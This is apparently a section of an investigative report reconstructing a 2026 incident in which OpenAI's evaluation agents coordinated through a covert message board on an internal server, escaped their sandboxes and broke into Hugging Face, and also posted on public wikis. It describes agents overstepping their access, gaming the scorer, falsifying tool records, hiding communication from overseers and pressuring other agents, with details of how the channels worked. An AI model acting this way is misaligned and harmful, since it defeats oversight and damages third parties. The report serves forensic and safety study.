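These attacks also reveal less about more independent agents because humans were involved. Much of the evidence about the operators came from what they typed, including their language, aims and claims of permission. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic estimates that people did only 10–20% of the work, mostly choosing targets and approving the next step. When agents coordinate without human direction, as they did in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, investigators may find thousands of tool calls and few words from any person. Even the attacker in the OALABS case often typed little, and a prompt such as "recon this" would not have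 identified him without the résumé and the home address.

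## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: reconstructing a network of agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person was directing them, so investigators had no operator's prompts to work from and had to reconstruct the network from the agents' actions and what they wrote to one another. It is the closest case so far to people uncovering an AI network through its records.

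OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data, called a "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of these tasks, and some are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access. But they could all install software from one internal server, which ran Artifactory. Agents used the server to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into Hugging Face's production systems.

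The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

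### Three bodies of records

| Records | Size | What they contain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, making up over 70,000 messages and files | What agents told one another | Which run of the model wrote each message |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 | Each agent's reasoning, tool calls and results | Times of individual actions |
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 actions | Commands and their effects | Which model was responsible |

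An agent posted a message by creating a folder on the server with the message as its name. The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, a request for ideas about a task whose specified flaw seemed useless. Agents began their messages with "zz" because their usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first.

OpenAI copied this part of the server on 20 July. About 87% of the 1.2 million message entries were fragments of files, which agents had encoded and split to fit into folder names. Each file took up about 180 entries on average, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much the agents communicated. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, but inspected far fewer. Some agents had administrator access to the server by 19 July, so they could have altered the board before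 OpenAI copied it. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded, and they think significant alteration is unlikely.

The third collection came partly from outside Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. According to a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and were working from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs.

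The total includes actions from before the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily counts, with 3,779 of the actions on 9 July, two days before agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face analysed the log with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands.

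### How the two companies connected their records

Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on its own server.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in somebody else's account at another company. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's server. Together, these findings showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

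Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, the software that would mark their answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 gave the scorer as their main interest and about 30 gave solutions or other agents' runs. These figures are rough, because an AI model sorted the agents and nobody checked its work in detail. But with only the commands, investigators could hardly have distinguished the two motives, since both would lead an agent to the same datasets.

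### From a chosen name to a transcript

The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. PHASEONE10841, which started the main board, took its name from its target program and the number of the flaw. At first, Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether each name belonged to a single agent.

They established this by matching the text of messages to commands in the transcripts. To post, an agent had to run a command that contained the new folder's name, and its transcript normally recorded that command. An investigator can therefore find the command that created a message and connect the name in the message to one transcript. The same method can identify readers, because a listing that an agent read appears in its transcript as a tool result. Once the investigators had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author. They concluded that a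 name usually referred to one agent.

One exception was "PHASEONE", an agent's name that the investigators took for a project phase until their third visit. Another came on 13 July, when one agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, each publishing a key that others could use to check whether later messages came from the same author. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A valid signature links messages to one key, but an investigator still needs the transcripts to find out which agent held it.

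Using both kinds of record can also settle questions that neither could alone. Agent 53927 agreed to run a test that might permanently crash its environment, announced the test on the board and never posted the result. On the board, a crashed agent looks the same as one that has lost interest. The transcript ends right after the test, which makes a crash much more likely.

### How much of the network the transcripts covered

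For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they were missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to its author. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

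For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz". This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which had already been collected, and brought the total to about 1,300.

The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search for the author of each. It found the exact action that created 93 of them. For six more, it found the probable author but not the exact action, mostly because the transcript had been cut short or a reset had erased part of it. It found no author for the remaining message.

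Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That is probably right, but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because with one failure in 100 the 95% interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

The test could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels. Some exchanged information elsewhere on the server, and others used outside services, including Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server during that period, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully.

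A complete transcript can also contain false records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, though these all appear to have been small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Hugging Face's own logs provide a partial check on the transcripts.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators could not tell which of two agents had discovered something first, or whether an agent had acted before or after it received an instruction.

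They looked for moments when an agent had learned the time from its environment, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If step $a$ happened at time $t_a$ and step $b$ at time $t_b$, the estimate for a step $i$ between them is

$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}(t_b - t_a)$$

For example, if step 200 happened at 10:00 and step 240 at 10:20, step 210 would be at about 10:05. The estimate will be wrong if one of the steps took much longer than the others.

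To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the method works well. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript are less reliable. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

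The results broadly match OpenAI's own timeline. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. They put the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. The two accounts are not fully independent, because both draw on OpenAI's data and OpenAI had seen drafts of Wijk and colleagues' report. They also disagree on some details. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials in the first discovery, while OpenAI counts 14.

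### What a reset erased

An agent's container, the isolated environment where its commands ran, sometimes reset. A reset removed recent activity from the agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state. The message board was on a separate server, so all the agent's posts remained. OpenAI redacted the technical details of the resets.

Two of the 100 sampled messages, both written by the same agent, came from a stretch that a reset had erased. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned seeing messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. If an agent had hired kestrel_88 just before a reset, its transcript might no longer mention the courier, but any post about the delivery would still be on the board.

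Agents responded by backing up their notes on the board. One also set up a program that posted at regular intervals, so that other agents could tell when a reset had happened by checking when the posts stopped. Investigators can date resets the same way. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board.

### A dossier passed between agents

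On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message on the main board, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] asked PHASEONE10841 for its full notes, and PHASEONE10841 compressed its findings into a file and posted them in several pieces.

The new agent's transcript shows that it read and used the dossier. It noted in its reasoning that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of source code because its predecessor already had. It then gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

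The handover left evidence in the sender's transcript, on the board and in the recipient's transcript. The board alone would show that the file was available, but not that anyone had acted on it. One agent wrote this dossier and another read it, whereas in the 2025 espionage campaign Claude wrote notes for human operators.

PHASEONE10841 also passed on a false warning, in one of its messages, that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained their flags. The agents had already worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task, and OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check. The message is therefore good evidence of what the agents were acting on, even though its claim about the scorer was false.

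### Working without the main model

OpenAI had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

Questioning the model might not have told the investigators much about the events, because a new run would know nothing about them without further training. It might have helped them understand the wording of the messages, because agents often understood posts that seem to give a human reader too little context. The investigators lost more by being unable to rerun the tasks to see whether the model would build another board.

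Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages. It once missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make the deception clear. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

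The investigators' findings vary in reliability. Anyone with both records can check whether a message on the board matches a command in a transcript word for word. The counts of agents with a particular motive are less reliable because they depend on the model's judgement, and the investigators checked only some of its work by hand.

### The deleted board and its replacement

The board that the investigators studied was not the agents' first.

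| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file |
| 13 May | Other agents find notes of this kind and start writing their own |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym agents that are using the server as a message board, but let the run continue |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the server unavailable |
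| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline and preserves its storage |
| 6 July | A rebuilt server goes online without the old messages |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 16:01 | OpenAI's date for the first write to a new board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 posts the first message on the main board |

Accounts of the deletion differ. Willison (2026), citing a talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the company deleted the messages. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's assurance that the switch to a new server erased them. But OpenAI states in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage. Most likely, the messages disappeared from the live system but survive in a stored copy. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch, so almost everything public about the first board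 comes from OpenAI.

The agents also needed less time than the two days between the rebuilt server and the new board suggest. The first agents in the transcripts started at about 21:00 on 7 July, 19 hours before OpenAI's date for the new board. The last two entries in the table may differ by seven hours because the two accounts use different starting points. PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders, and about seven hours later it used one to send a message.

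#### A habit from training

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that models wrote during training. It found that agents sometimes left notes on shared systems, that other agents discovered the notes and began to collaborate, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI also reports that the agents behind the new board had been trained while the first board was available. Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June.

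A habit of this kind is stored in the weights, so it could survive the deletion. But OpenAI has not compared the model with an otherwise identical one that never had access to a board. Although 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, this is not strong evidence of such a habit, because neither report gives the number of agents that OpenAI launched on each model.

#### Leftover material

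There is only weak evidence that agents on 8 July instead found instructions left by their predecessors. OpenAI had replaced the server, and the new board used folder names, whereas the old one had used file contents. PHASEONE10841's reasoning also shows it working the idea out in stages. It discovered that it could create folders, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and later realised that it could ask them for help through folder names.

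Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agent may have taken "zz" from a repository called "zzhacked", which it saw when it first looked at that part of the server. They do not explain who created the repository.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access.

#### Independent rediscovery

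Agents repeatedly invented the same things separately. On 8 July, a smaller board was already active on another part of the server about five hours before PHASEONE10841, who did not know about it, posted its first message. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and others then copied the second agent.

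The agents mostly ran on the same model, had similar tasks and shared a server, so these inventions are less independent than two strangers' would be. A habit from training would produce the same pattern.

The evidence best fits a combination of training and rediscovery. Training probably made the agents quick to look for one another, impossible tasks gave them a reason to, and the shared server gave them a way. OpenAI similarly concluded that earlier training likely made the idea of using the server as a message board more obvious. A better test would compare the research model with a version trained without any message board, running both on identical clean servers. OpenAI's report does not describe such an experiment.

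The difference between a habit and leftover material matters to an investigator. If the first board had contained kestrel_88's handle and the agents rebuilt the board from habit, the handle would not be on the second board, and the investigator would need the preserved copy of the old server to find it.

### Message boards on other people's websites

OpenAI's agents also left messages on public websites. In late August 2026, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity found thousands of these messages on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

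According to tbreak (2026), agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, succeeded on 24 May and became much more active in June, when they began addressing one another and pooling answers. The first attempt came a day before an agent left the first note on OpenAI's server. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. If so, agents began using two separate systems in this way at almost the same time, which is further evidence that the behaviour comes from a general tendency rather than from leftover material on one server.

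Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, because an agent that lost its memory in a reset might return under a new name, and two agents might choose the same one. OpenAI's investigators could check names against transcripts, but the researchers who found the wiki had only the public pages.

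The agents were probably working on difficult research questions, with permission to read the web but not to post. The researchers told Reuters that agents had exploited quirks in older wikis and other sites that accept edits through non-standard commands. Reuters reported that agents had used at least ten more sites as message boards. Fortune (2026) describes further sites where agents had posted messages and shared data.

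These messages served as shared memory on somebody else's computer, and shutting down the agents would not remove them. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the agents also left backup pages that could survive a clean-up. An investigator who finds one page should look for copies elsewhere on the site and ask the owner for the edit history and server logs.

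The researchers could make the discovery without access to OpenAI's systems because the sites were public. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, depended on the company for both the board and the transcripts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as an example of another developer's agents improvising message boards during cybersecurity tests. When agents use a public code repository as a message board, its version history can preserve text that has since been replaced, along with the account and time of each change.

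### Agents that recruited other agents

PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One such agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. The assignment and the pressure remain on the board, while KAM1196A's hesitation appears in the transcript.

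But the recruits were other AI agents. The agents in this incident coordinated with one another and did not run human sources.

Wijk and colleagues describe no person who took instructions from the agents, reported to them or received payment. The agents came closest when one found that the sandbox it had taken over had access to email credentials, and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the plan after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. Other agents requested access to datasets through Hugging Face's website, and a few of those requests succeeded.
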